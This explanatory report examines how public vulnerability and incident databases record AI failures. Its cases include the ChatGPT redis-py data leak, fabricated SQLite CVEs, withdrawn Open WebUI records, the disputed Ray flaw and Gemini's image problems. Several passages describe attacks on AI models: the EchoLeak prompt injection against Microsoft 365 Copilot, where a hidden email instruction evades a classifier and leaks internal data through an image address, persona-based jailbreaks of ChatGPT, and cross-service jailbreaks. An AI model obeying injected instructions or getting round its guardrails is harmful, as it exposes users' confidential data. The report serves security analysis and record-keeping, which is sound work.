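# How accurately public vulnerability and incident records describe AI system failures

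## What the public records are and how an entry is made

Public records of software failures come in two kinds. A vulnerability record describes a flaw that an attacker could use, and security teams read it to decide what to patch. An incident record describes an event that harmed someone or nearly did, and researchers and governments read it to learn how AI systems harm people. Most records of either kind consist of a paragraph and a few fields. Both kinds now cover AI products, and a single failure can appear in both.

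On 20 March 2023, some users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could see the titles of strangers' conversations, and the company took the service offline. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* reports that payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window may also have been visible. The cause was a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to connect to a database called Redis, and did not involve the language model. The library reused connections. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. This usually produced an error, but sometimes the leftover data had the expected format and one user received another user's information. At 1 a.m. that day, OpenAI made a server change that caused a spike in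 cancelled requests, and the leak followed.

Six days later, the CVE Program published a vulnerability record. *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) describes how redis-py can send one client the answer to an unrelated request, and mentions ChatGPT only in a note. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 516* lists ChatGPT as the implicated system, OpenAI as the alleged developer (the company that trains the model) and deployer (the company that offers it to users), and "AI" as the main cause. In July, South Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won over the exposure of 687 Korean users' data. OECD's *OpenAI Fined for ChatGPT Data Breach Exposing South Korean Users' Personal Information* (2023) classes the event as a malfunction of "the AI system ChatGPT", although its summary also mentions a caching issue. The vulnerability record covers the library but contains almost nothing about the people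 whose data leaked. The incident records do cover those people, but someone who searched only there could easily conclude that the AI had revealed their details in its answers.

### Who writes the records, and from what

Other vulnerability records build on CVE records. The organisations authorised to write CVE records, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), include software vendors, open-source projects, security researchers and national response teams. A CNA works from a finder's report and, if it is the vendor, from inside knowledge of the product. Staff at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, then add structured data from public information. The code host GitHub publishes advisories for developers who build on other people's packages, so package names and patched versions matter most there. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie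 Mellon University uses information from finders and vendors to write vulnerability notes for vendors and system administrators. Infosec Institute's *How to reserve a CVE* recommends that finders contact CERT/CC when a vendor moves too slowly or resists patching.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) fits loosely into this family. AVID's *Database* distinguishes reports, which document one occurrence with evidence, from vulnerabilities, which describe a recurring failure mode. Reports come in four grades. An "issue" is based on one sample or a handful, an "advisory" on a qualitative look at several incidents, a "measurement" on data and a metric, and a "detection" on a measurement that passes some threshold or statistical test. The evidence comes from automated model scans, volunteers and other databases, and the intended readers are developers and security staff who build with general-purpose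 AI. For now the maintainers add only reports because, according to Majumdar in *What's New in AVID*, the community has not settled on a definition of an AI vulnerability.

Incident records are based mainly on journalism. Human editors run the AI Incident Database (AIID), which is modeled partly on the CVE Program and aims to make repeat failures less likely. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor for policymakers. A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), indexes similar public reports using its own methods, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

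Incident databases depend on news because hardly anyone has to report an AI failure publicly, so a harm that no journalist notices will rarely reach them. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the legal duties as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires some providers and deployers to report serious incidents to authorities, but nobody has a mandate to pool or publish those reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover a few frontier developers and only the most serious events, again without public disclosure.

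### How a CVE record comes about

Someone who finds a flaw normally contacts the vendor first. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, the CNA whose scope best fits the product gets the first chance to assign an identifier, and that CNA is often the vendor. If the flaw is already public and the CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body decides whether a vulnerability exists and can direct another CNA to act. For products whose vendor is not a CNA, the non-profit MITRE serves as the CNA of last resort. MITRE prefers that the vendor make the request, but accepts one from the finder when the vendor refuses or cannot be reached, provided the claim seems unique and valid. MITRE's form has fields for problem type, vendor, product, version, description and references. MITRE welcomes a severity score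 but does not require one.

The CNA then decides whether a vulnerability exists. The CVE Program requires "reasonable evidence" and leaves much to the CNA's judgement. If the vendor says that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree. If a CNA still cannot decide after an honest effort, it should assign an identifier anyway, so that people can discuss the problem under one name. The rules do not require a CNA to reproduce the flaw, and a CNA may not refuse a request merely because the product is an AI system.

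A CNA must publish the CVE record within 72 hours of disclosing its identifier. The record needs a prose description, at least one public reference, at least one product with the status "affected" or "unknown", and a type or cause. Since August, a CNA may leave the cause unspecified until it has enough information. If every known affected product exists only as a hosted service, the CNA must tag the record to indicate this. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one identifier, so ChatGPT would not get its own CVE record for the redis-py bug.

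MITRE's 2023 record for redis-py contained less than this, with "n/a" in the fields for vendor, product, version and problem type. Enrichment, the adding of structured data after publication, filled the gaps. According to the change history in NVD's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), NIST analysts added a list of affected versions on 5 April, along with the label CWE-193 (off-by-one error) from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw. They also assessed the flaw using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a severity score from 0 to 10 from answers to set questions. They judged that an attacker could reach the flaw over a network without an account, but that exploiting it was hard and would expose only limited information. This gave a low score of 3.7. Nearly two years later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own assessment, including that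 it knew of no exploitation. NIST cut back its enrichment work in 2026, so enrichment on this scale is no longer routine.

Other databases then copy the record, and tools act on the copies. A dependency scanner compares the package names and version numbers in a software project with those listed as affected in an advisory database, and raises an alert when they match. A mistake in either the name or the version number produces a false alarm or a missed vulnerability. NIST's first list covered every redis-py version before 4.3.6. A later revision starts at 4.2.0, so a scanner using the first list would have flagged earlier versions needlessly.

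Copies of an entry are not always updated when the original is corrected. On 30 March 2023 MITRE rewrote the description and removed the words "as used in ChatGPT and other products". The old phrase remains in the GitHub Advisory Database's *redis-py Race Condition vulnerability* (2023), last updated that June, and in GitLab's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), which GitLab uses for dependency scanning and updated as late as October 2024. It is also in OSV's *PYSEC-2023-45* (2023), a machine-readable version. GitLab's copy still describes the fixes as "believed to be incomplete", while OSV's describes the remaining problem as a separate vulnerability, so a reader can find three descriptions of one bug under the same CVE number.

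### How an incident entry comes about

The AIID entry for the ChatGPT leak began with two stories on the news site Mashable, one about the shutdown and one about the payment data. For each submission, an editor decides whether the event meets the database's definition of an incident, and whether it is new or belongs with an existing entry. The editor then writes a title and a description and fills in the date, the alleged developer and deployer, the implicated system and the people harmed. The wording is careful, with "reportedly" appearing twice in the title of Incident 516 and the responsible parties listed under the heading "Alleged". *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found these core fields filled in for almost all entries in the database, which by March 2026 held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports.

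Labels are added last, and their coverage is less complete. Annotators classify incidents under separate taxonomies for type of harm, technical cause and so on. When Paeth and colleagues wrote in 2024, the AIID had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had labels from a taxonomy of harms and 188 from a taxonomy of technical causes. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* explains that the project has started using language models to keep up with the volume. A language model assigned the "AI" label in the cause field of Incident 516. The field records which entity "is presented as the main cause", so at best it reflects how the press told the story. Both Mashable headlines mention a bug, and neither presents the model as the cause.

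The OECD's monitor automates more of the process. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model then writes the monitor's summary, a justification for counting the event as an incident or a hazard, and a justification for each article. In the entry on the Korean fine, some of the article justifications mention a caching bug or an open-source library but still conclude that the AI system malfunctioned. That conclusion is correct only if "AI system" means the whole ChatGPT service, including the software around the model. This broad definition is defensible for a privacy regulator, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether models leak data.

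### Weakness, vulnerability, attack, incident, hazard

People use the words "weakness", "vulnerability", "attack", "incident" and "hazard" loosely, which makes the records worse. A weakness is a type of mistake, independent of any product, such as treating untrusted text as a command. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a particular product that somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attack exploits a vulnerability. The OECD's 2024 paper reserves "incident" for actual harm and "hazard" for potential danger, according to the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. The AIID, by contrast, counts a near miss as an incident and files harm that has yet to occur as an "issue".

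EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows the differences. Copilot answers questions about an organisation's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found that they could send an employee an email with hidden instructions for the model, a technique called prompt injection. According to BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), when the employee later asked Copilot a related question, its search function pulled the email into the model's input. The model followed the hidden instructions, gathered internal data and put it into the address of an image. The employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image.

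In EchoLeak, the weakness is injection. The vulnerability is the specific flaw in Copilot, to which Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711. The attack is the crafted email and everything it triggers. No incident is known. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw outside the laboratory, and it fixed the service before the flaw became public. Until the fix, EchoLeak was a serious hazard.

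Entries in the OECD's monitor can classify a hazard as an incident on little evidence. OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024) covers conference research on Copilot. Its machine-written text on one article finds "actual harms", while its text on a Wired article finds a hazard because "No actual harm is reported". OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) classifies a later Copilot flaw as an incident because Microsoft patched it "after being exploited". But the summary describes only what the flaw allowed attackers to do, credits the security firm Varonis with finding it, and identifies no victim, so it would fit a demonstration by researchers as well as a theft.

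### The layers of a deployed AI system

What users call "the AI" is a set of parts that different people control and repair in different ways, and a failure can start in any of them.

| Layer | What it contains | Who controls it | How they fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, including any learned habit of refusing | Developer | Train the model further or replace it |
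| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message | Deployer | Edit the text |
| Filters | Separate programs that check what goes into or comes out of the model | Deployer, or the developer or vendor that supplies the filter | Adjust or replace the filter and leave the model alone |
| Application code | Search, tools, permissions, display of answers, third-party libraries | Deployer and the libraries' maintainers | Patch the code |
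| Hosting | Servers, network settings, accounts | Deployer or cloud provider | Change the settings or patch the servers |

Even when one company controls every row, as OpenAI largely does for ChatGPT, the repairs differ. A deployer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Retraining takes far longer, and its effects are harder to confine because a change meant for one behaviour can alter others.

The difference between trained refusals and filters matters most for reading AI records, because the two look alike from outside. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer may have trained the model to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model or the answer before it reached the user. A trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too, while a filter is separate and is absent when someone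 runs the model alone. The word "guardrail" covers both. Dozens of AVID's 2026 reports have titles of the form "Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak", and the title alone doesn't identify which kind of guardrail failed.

The EchoLeak attack exploited weaknesses in several layers of Copilot. Copilot's filter against prompt injection was a classifier separate from the model, and Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* lists its evasion as one of several bypasses the attack chained together. The model then followed instructions it should have ignored, which is a matter of training. The application let an outsider's email into the same input as confidential files, and its web security settings trusted Microsoft Teams and SharePoint addresses that an attacker could abuse. Blocking any one of these steps might have stopped the attack, so what counts as the cause depends partly on which repair one has in mind.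 The CVE Program's rules advise CNAs not to treat the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability in itself, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Evading a classifier may therefore get no CVE record until it leads to something else, such as stolen data.

### What it means for a record to be accurate

A record's accuracy depends on at least five things: whether the flaw exists, whether the record has the right product, cause and severity, and whether its status reflects what people now know about fixes and exploitation. A record can be accurate on one of these and wrong on another.

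In CVE-2023-28858, for example, the flaw was real, and the library's maintainers changed their code because of it. The description gives the right product, but the product field, which is easier for software to read, was empty at publication. NIST classified the cause as an "off-by-one error", which fits the symptom of answers arriving one place out of step. GitHub used "race condition" in its title, meaning a flaw that depends on the timing of events, which fits the badly timed cancellation that produced the symptom. The low severity score rates the library in general and does not reflect the bug's effects at a company holding millions of people's conversations. The status kept changing because the first fix did not cover every case, and a second CVE record, CVE-2023-28859, covered the rest.

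Copies of the EchoLeak record also disagree. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw as CWE-77, command injection, with a score of 9.3. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, from a security company, lists it under the broader injection label CWE-74, with a score of 7.5. Two examples are too few to give an error rate. Most of the measured rates come from studies of software vulnerabilities in general, and applying them to AI products assumes that CNAs and analysts handle flaws in a chatbot about as well as flaws in a software library.

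Testing that assumption requires ground truth, meaning independent evidence of what went wrong. For redis-py, this evidence is easy to get. The CVE record links to the public bug report, the proposed repair and a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after. Anyone can install version 4.5.2, cancel a request at the wrong moment, see the stray answer arrive, and repeat the test with 4.5.3.

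None of this works for Copilot. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's record, is tagged as covering an exclusively hosted service and has a dash in place of a version number and a one-sentence description. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published the record on 11 June, by which time no outsider could run the vulnerable version. The record does not specify whether the engineers changed the filter, the search function, the handling of links or the model. Repeating the attack would reveal little, because a model's answers vary between attempts and the company can alter any layer without notice. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the finders' account and the vendor's statements. For models with downloadable weights, an outsider can test the model itself for as long as the files exist, but not the system prompt and filters that a deployer was using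 with it on the day it failed.

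## Whether the recorded flaw exists: invented, disputed and withdrawn entries

A CVE record can be wrong about whether the flaw exists. The risk is highest when the CNA did not make the product and has little evidence beyond the finder's report.

### What stands between a report and a record

A finder who asks MITRE, the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) of last resort, for an identifier must state a good-faith belief that the flaw is real and new. MITRE then assesses "to the extent practical" whether reasonable evidence exists. It expects most of these requests to involve lower-risk flaws in software with few users, so it has little reason to investigate each one at length.

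Two of the CVE Program's rules could catch an invented flaw, but both have gaps. A CNA that did not make the product should try to notify the supplier, who is best placed to recognize a false report. But a CNA of last resort may skip this step to save effort if the supplier is not a CNA. Every record also needs a public reference with information about the specific vulnerability, but the finder can write that reference by posting an advisory on GitHub and then citing it in the request.

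The NVD and CISA analysts who score records after publication rely on public information, so if an advisory describes an invented attack, they score it as if it were real. They also can't keep up with new records, and NVD's backlog had passed 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented*. A report can therefore go from a web form to a critical rating without anyone reproducing the flaw. The Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, calls this an "honor system". He explains that CNAs that write records about other people's code often lack the money, software or details needed to check a claim.

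### The SQLite fabrications

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published 55 advisories. Many concerned SQLite, a widely used database engine, and others an image library and an audio library. MITRE turned some of them into CVE records. Berger (2026) examined six of the SQLite records for the security company JFrog in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*. Their scores ranged from 7.5 to 9.8, and three had critical ratings in the NVD.

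All six advisories described a "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Berger read the source code of the versions named in the advisories, compiled the official releases and ran each advisory's attack code with a tool that detects memory errors. None of the attacks worked. Two advisories located the flaw in functions that did not exist in the version they named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that ends at line 2706. A fourth listed the flaw as fixed in SQLite 3.51.3, but the developers had not changed the relevant file since the previous version. Some of the attack code was not valid input, so SQLite rejected it before reaching the supposedly vulnerable part.

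The evidence on the other advisories is weaker. Berger reports that a "broader audit" found 54 of the 55 to be fabricated and one to describe a real bug with unverified details, but does not explain how the audit worked. Two other facts support the finding. Hipp (2026), SQLite's lead developer, reported in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that a random sample had turned up no valid records. MITRE then rejected the batch on 31 July. Berger also ran the advisories through a detector, which classed them as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but an advisory about a function that does not exist is false whether a person or a language model wrote it.

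Hipp says that MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers and demanded far more proof to remove the records than it had to publish them. In the meantime, the Linux company Red Hat had given one of the invented flaws the maximum severity score of 10.0. A day later it lowered the score to 7.6, still treating the flaw as real.

The figure of 54 out of 55 shows that the CVE process can let through a whole batch of invented entries. It is not an error rate for CVE records in general, because JFrog looked at one suspicious account, or for records about AI products, because SQLite is ordinary software. The same weakness applies to any AI product whose CNA relies on outside reports, and invented entries could be harder to expose there. Berger could refute the SQLite claims because the source code of every version is public, but if someone invented a flaw in a hosted chatbot, outsiders would have only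 the company's denial to go on.

A project can protect itself by becoming a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and deciding on its own records. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, did this, and *a CVE dispute* lists "No more bogus CVEs" among the benefits. Richard Hipp, the creator of SQLite, looked at the procedure and decided it was too much bureaucracy.

### What people who handle reports are seeing

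The CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on AI-assisted bug hunting on 30 July. More than 700 people registered, and 49% of those polled worked on receiving and validating reports. Many participants described a sharp rise in false positives and duplicates, and some had seen the number of reports grow tenfold or more. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described AI-assisted reports that refer to files and functions missing from the project, as the SQLite advisories did. Several participants added that bad reports now look professional, so they can no longer be identified by careless presentation.

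Duplicates cause a different problem, because the flaw is usually real. Ken Williams of Broadcom described companies finding a vulnerability themselves and then receiving a report of it from outsiders months later. Unless someone recognises that the two findings match, one flaw may end up with two CVE records.

A minority of respondents thought reports were improving, with clearer writing and better demonstrations of the attack. The organisers treated the poll as a trial run, and their notes contain no false-positive rate. The complaints also concern reports as they arrive, before a CNA has decided whether to publish anything. They are about AI used to find flaws in all kinds of software, so they provide little evidence of how often records on AI products are wrong.

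One simple remedy is to check whether the files and functions named in a report exist. Ayala's team is building a tool that does this, and it would probably have caught at least two of the six SQLite records that Berger tested. MITRE planned several changes for the second half of 2026, including a form that requires better data and software to help sort the claims.

The CVE Program has set extra requirements for companies that develop the most advanced AI models and want to publish CVE records for flaws they discover. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which runs for six months before a review, these companies must provide reproducible evidence, have a human validate it, check for duplicates, and notify the supplier before going public. They may not assign an identifier if the supplier is a CNA. Otherwise, they may publish after 72 hours, provided no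 other CNA has done so.

Reproducible evidence is a much higher standard than the "reasonable evidence" that other CNAs need, but only the companies in the pilot have to meet it. Anyone else can use one of those companies' models to write a report and send it to MITRE under the ordinary rules.

### Disputed and rejected records

A CVE record is always in the reserved, published or rejected state, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*. "Disputed" is a tag on a published record, not a milder form of rejection. Anyone may challenge a record, and if the parties cannot agree, the CNA can add the tag with an explanation. The record remains valid, and the tag may stay on it indefinitely. When a CNA rejects a record, it withdraws the identifier, and a notice replaces the description.

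The labels "disputed" and "rejected" do not establish whether a flaw exists. The CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* has allowed a CNA of last resort to publish a record as disputed when the evidence does not prove a vulnerability, so the label can apply to a claim that nobody has confirmed. The same label can also apply to a flaw that everyone can reproduce but the vendor considers harmless. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7999* shows a record that its CNA rejected as a duplicate of another, so the underlying flaw may well be real. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25251 REJECTED* (2026) shows one that MITRE rejected while it reviewed the source of the information. MITRE said it might publish the record again.

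Few CVE records are rejected or disputed. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) examined the history of the CVE List, the program's master copy of all records, in January 2026. Of about 38,900 published records with a 2025 number, CNAs had rejected 103, or roughly a quarter of 1%. Of those, 18 had carried a dispute tag and 85 never had. Another 120 records were still under dispute. These figures cover all software. runZero suggests that most records may be basically fine, or that disputing one may be so tedious that few people bother. A third possibility is that nobody with the right knowledge has looked yet, which would make the rejection rate a poor guide to the error rate.

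### Open WebUI's withdrawn records

Two records about Open WebUI, an application that gives people a chat interface to AI models on their own servers, fit that third explanation. The bug bounty platform huntr, which is also a CNA, published both in March 2025. Open WebUI challenged them on 8 July 2026, and huntr withdrew them eight days later, almost 16 months after publishing them. Both would have been among the undisputed records in runZero's January count.

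CVE-2024-7959 describes a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses. The finder reported that a user could change the address Open WebUI uses to contact OpenAI, and so reach internal services and steal secrets. The severity score was 7.7, on the assumption that an attacker needed only an ordinary account. Open WebUI's *CVE-2024-7959* (2026) objects that changing the address requires an administrator's credentials, as it did in the finder's own demonstration. Administrators can already run any code on the server, so the attack gives them no new abilities.

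CVE-2024-7033 concerns a function for downloading models. On Windows, a specially written web address could make the function save a file outside its intended folder. Open WebUI's *CVE-2024-7033* (2026) accepts this but again argues that only an administrator can do it. Unlike in the SQLite cases, both Open WebUI functions existed and did much of what the finders described. If Open WebUI is right, though, no attacker could gain anything from them.

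Open WebUI has an interest in getting such records withdrawn, but other sources confirm the withdrawals. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-7033 (GCVE-0-2024-7033)* (2025), a copy of the CVE List entry from Luxembourg's incident response centre, shows the state "REJECTED" from 16 July 2026. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7959* (2025) lists the same state and date for the other record. The reasons are harder to confirm. Open WebUI says that huntr accepted its arguments, but huntr's notice states only that the CNA has "rejected or withdrawn" the identifier, which barely meets the CVE Program's requirement for an explanation.

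The official databases properly cleared the withdrawn entries, but copies elsewhere took longer to update. The change histories in NVD's *CVE-2024-7959* and *CVE-2024-7033* show that NVD removed the severity scores, the weakness label and the list of affected versions from each. OpenCVE's page for CVE-2024-7959 showed "Score: 7.7 High" directly below the rejection notice, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-7033* (2025) showed a score of 7.2. Both pages date from soon after the withdrawal and still gave NVD's old status, so OpenCVE may have removed the scores once it imported NVD's changes.

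The problem lasted for months in other databases. On 30 October, Open WebUI's *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases* checked how several of them presented the application's 26 rejected records.

| Database | Shown as active | Marked as rejected | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive Technologies | 26 | 0 | |
| Vulmon | 20 | 6 | |
| SentinelOne | 9 | 5 | 12 not listed |
| INCIBE-CERT | 1 | 25 | Scores remain on the 25 |
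| BaseFortify | 0 | 26 | Most keep a score and a machine-written summary |
| Rapid7 | 0 | 26 | One keeps its score |

Open WebUI picked databases that it had already complained to, so the table can't show how common stale copies are overall. Open WebUI also acknowledges that three of the 26 were duplicates of flaws in other people's libraries, so a database that still lists those may be describing real flaws. A single database can also treat withdrawn records inconsistently. SentinelOne showed nine of Open WebUI's withdrawn records as active, but SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-26809* correctly labels another product's withdrawn record "Not a Vulnerability".

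### How machine-written summaries revive a withdrawn flaw

BaseFortify's page for CVE-2024-7959 has a "Rejected" badge and the withdrawal notice. Open WebUI's *AI Summaries of Rejected CVEs* reports that the page also has an AI-generated "Executive Summary" stating that the flaw "can be exploited to access internal services". On Vulners, another database, machine-written text about a withdrawn record advises organisations to upgrade to a patched version. Open WebUI points out that no patched version exists because there was no flaw to fix.

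Open WebUI blames the structure of the data. Many copies of a withdrawn record mention the withdrawal in only one sentence of the description field, while the title, score, product and weakness label still describe a live flaw. A language model that summarises all these fields will also describe a live flaw. Open WebUI proposes checking the record's state first and generating nothing if the CNA has rejected it.

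This is plausible, but at least some of the summaries may simply be older than the withdrawals. The BaseFortify summary closely follows the original description of CVE-2024-7959, including its remark about reaching secrets and running commands. The withdrawal removed that description from the official record, so the model probably worked from the old text. Open WebUI's *BaseFortify by Axxemble* concludes that the summary of another record was also probably older than the withdrawal. If so, checking the record's state before writing a summary would not have helped. The database would also need to delete existing summaries when a CNA withdraws a record.

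A person who opens the BaseFortify page can see the badge, but software that reads only the summary or the score will miss it. Berger warns that an AI agent assigned to fix vulnerabilities might alter working code to repair a flaw that never existed, although he reports no case of this happening.

### Ray: a disputed record of a real attack

Readers can wrongly dismiss a real flaw because its record is marked "disputed". MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) concerns Ray, Anyscale's framework for spreading AI workloads across many computers. It describes how a remote attacker can run code through the interface that Ray uses to accept jobs. The record is published with a "disputed" tag, and its description includes Anyscale's view that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray's documentation warns against using Ray outside a strictly controlled network.

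Attackers used the flaw anyway, starting in September 2023, two months before MITRE published the record, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. CISA gave the flaw a score of 9.8, but its March 2024 assessment, still part of the record, mentions a proof of concept and no real attacks. GitHub rates the flaw as critical, but OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) shows that GitHub did not review its own advisory until September 2025.

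The tag is accurate, but Anyscale's dispute is about responsibility. Nobody denies that an outsider who can reach the interface can run code on the machines behind it. Anyscale holds that keeping outsiders away is the customer's job. Similarly, a model's developer and the company deploying it may each expect the other to block an attack. A security team that skipped disputed records because it assumed they were probably false would have left its Ray servers open to attackers who were already active.

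CNAs sometimes accept the argument that a product was never meant to be used in the way an attack requires. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-15603* reproduces the notice for another withdrawn Open WebUI record, about a secret key that was the same in every copy of the software. Open WebUI explained that every supported way of starting the application replaced the key, and the CNA agreed that there was no security issue. Ray's case is weaker because its users had to isolate the network themselves, whereas Open WebUI's supported start-up methods removed the danger automatically. Ray has offered token authentication since version 2.52.0, but users must enable it.

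Under the CVE Program's current rules, CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it lets an attacker in directly, but they may make an exception for defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. The pilot for AI companies is stricter, with instructions not to assign an identifier when the attack depends on an installation that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance. That should keep out many trivial findings, but if a participant had found the Ray flaw and accepted Anyscale's account of what it supports, the disputed CVE record might not exist.

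## Training, instructions or filters: how records blame the wrong layer

A record can describe a real failure and name the right product but attribute the failure to the wrong part of that product. With AI products, people can easily mistake a failure caused by the deployer's instructions, filters or application code for one caused by the model's training, because users see only the output, which often looks the same in both cases.

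### One behaviour, several possible causes

A chatbot's refusal may come from training or a filter, as with the question about nerve agents, or from a system prompt that tells the model to avoid the subject.

In many image generators, another possible source of failure is a step that rewrites the user's request. A program, often a language model, expands a few words into a longer description, and the image model draws from that description. If a user asks for doctors and gets only men, the image model may have picked up that pattern from its training pictures. But when a request for a medieval king produces a woman, the image model may have correctly followed a rewritten request that described a woman.

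The most reliable way to find the responsible layer is to remove the others. If a model's weights are public, anyone can run it without a system prompt or filter, and a refusal that persists almost certainly comes from training. Testers can often use a hosted model through the developer's API with their own system prompt, although the company may still apply filters or instructions they can't see. For an image generator, the key evidence is the text that reached the image model. If it contains words the user never typed, a tester can send the original words straight to the image model and compare the pictures.

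Outsiders usually have only weaker clues. A filter tends to return the same message each time, while a model varies its wording. An answer that disappears halfway through suggests a filter on the output. A sudden change in behaviour suggests an edit to the prompt or the code, but companies also replace models without notice. The model's own explanation is a poor guide, because a language model can produce a convincing but false account of its instructions.

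### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that it drew America's founding fathers and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of various races. It also refused some ordinary requests. Google apologised and paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. The AI Incident Database recorded this as *Incident 645*, titled "Seeming Pattern of Gemini Bias and Sociotechnical Training Failures Harm Google's Reputation". In a note, the editor adds that "further refinement in training may have been beneficial". Most readers would conclude that Google had trained the model badly.

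Google's own explanation is less specific. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, writes that the company built the feature on an image model called Imagen 2 and "tuned" it to show a range of people. The tuning did not allow for requests where a range made no sense. Separately, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

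"Tuning" is ambiguous here. In machine learning, fine-tuning is further training, which changes the model's weights, but engineers also tune a product when they rewrite an instruction or adjust a filter's threshold. Raghavan applies the word to the feature in the Gemini app, which he describes as separate from Google's underlying models, and this suggests a change to the product. But he also says that "the model" became too cautious, which suggests a change to the weights. He adds that this happened "over time". Weights don't change by themselves after training, so somebody must have changed something, which could have been the weights, the instructions or a filter.

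Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) offers a more precise explanation. Gemini seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" to users' requests before passing them to the image model. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 usually drew chief executives as white men, a bias that came from its training data, so in July 2022 OpenAI likewise began adding words such as "Black" or "female" to requests without showing them to users. Ars Technica had also noticed the technique in Meta's image generator. If Gemini worked this way, Google could have corrected the historical pictures by editing an instruction, without further training.

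The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but thin, consisting only of the resemblance to other products and a claim by someone on X to have persuaded Gemini to describe how the system worked. Even proof that Gemini rewrote requests would not rule out training as the cause. If a language model did the rewriting, it may have been following an instruction or have learned in training to add such terms.

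The complaints in February 2024 were about the diversity terms that companies add to counteract what image models learn from biased pictures. The quickest way to prevent images of multiracial Nazi soldiers would have been to stop adding those terms. One could still argue that training was the original problem and that the editor of Incident 645 was roughly right, because more training might have reduced the underlying bias and made the terms unnecessary.

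Incident 645 also combines failures that may have had different causes. Its 35 reports include stories about Gemini's written answers on Narendra Modi, Stalin and paedophilia, which did not come from an image model. The editor acknowledges that the cases are "distinct" but suggests one remedy for all of them. The editor hedges with "seeming" and "may" but mentions no cause except training, even though the attached reports include the Ars Technica article on hidden prompts. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Google's tuning of the image feature went wrong in a layer that Google did not identify, though training may still have been involved.

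Other entries use "filter" just as loosely. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users*, a page of incidents that harmed the chatbot's users, includes Incident 420, in which people got round ChatGPT's "content and keyword filters" by methods such as creating personas. A persona changes how the model responds, so these users may have been defeating trained refusals. If so, the editor blamed filters for a weakness in training, the reverse of what may have happened with Gemini. The database's *GPT-4o*, a similar page for an OpenAI model, includes Incident 729, whose title gives "Inadequate Filtering" as the cause of spam and pornographic phrases among the model's Chinese tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes). Here "filtering" means cleaning the data used to build the model, so someone searching the database for failed filters would find a problem with training data.

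### A security note that names services but no layer

Security records can leave out the layer. The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) describes two ways of wording requests so that chatbots give answers they would normally refuse. It lists eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, as affected by one jailbreak, and seven of them as affected by the other. The note describes the jailbreaks as bypassing "safety guardrails" but does not specify whether these are trained refusals, instructions in a system prompt or separate filters.

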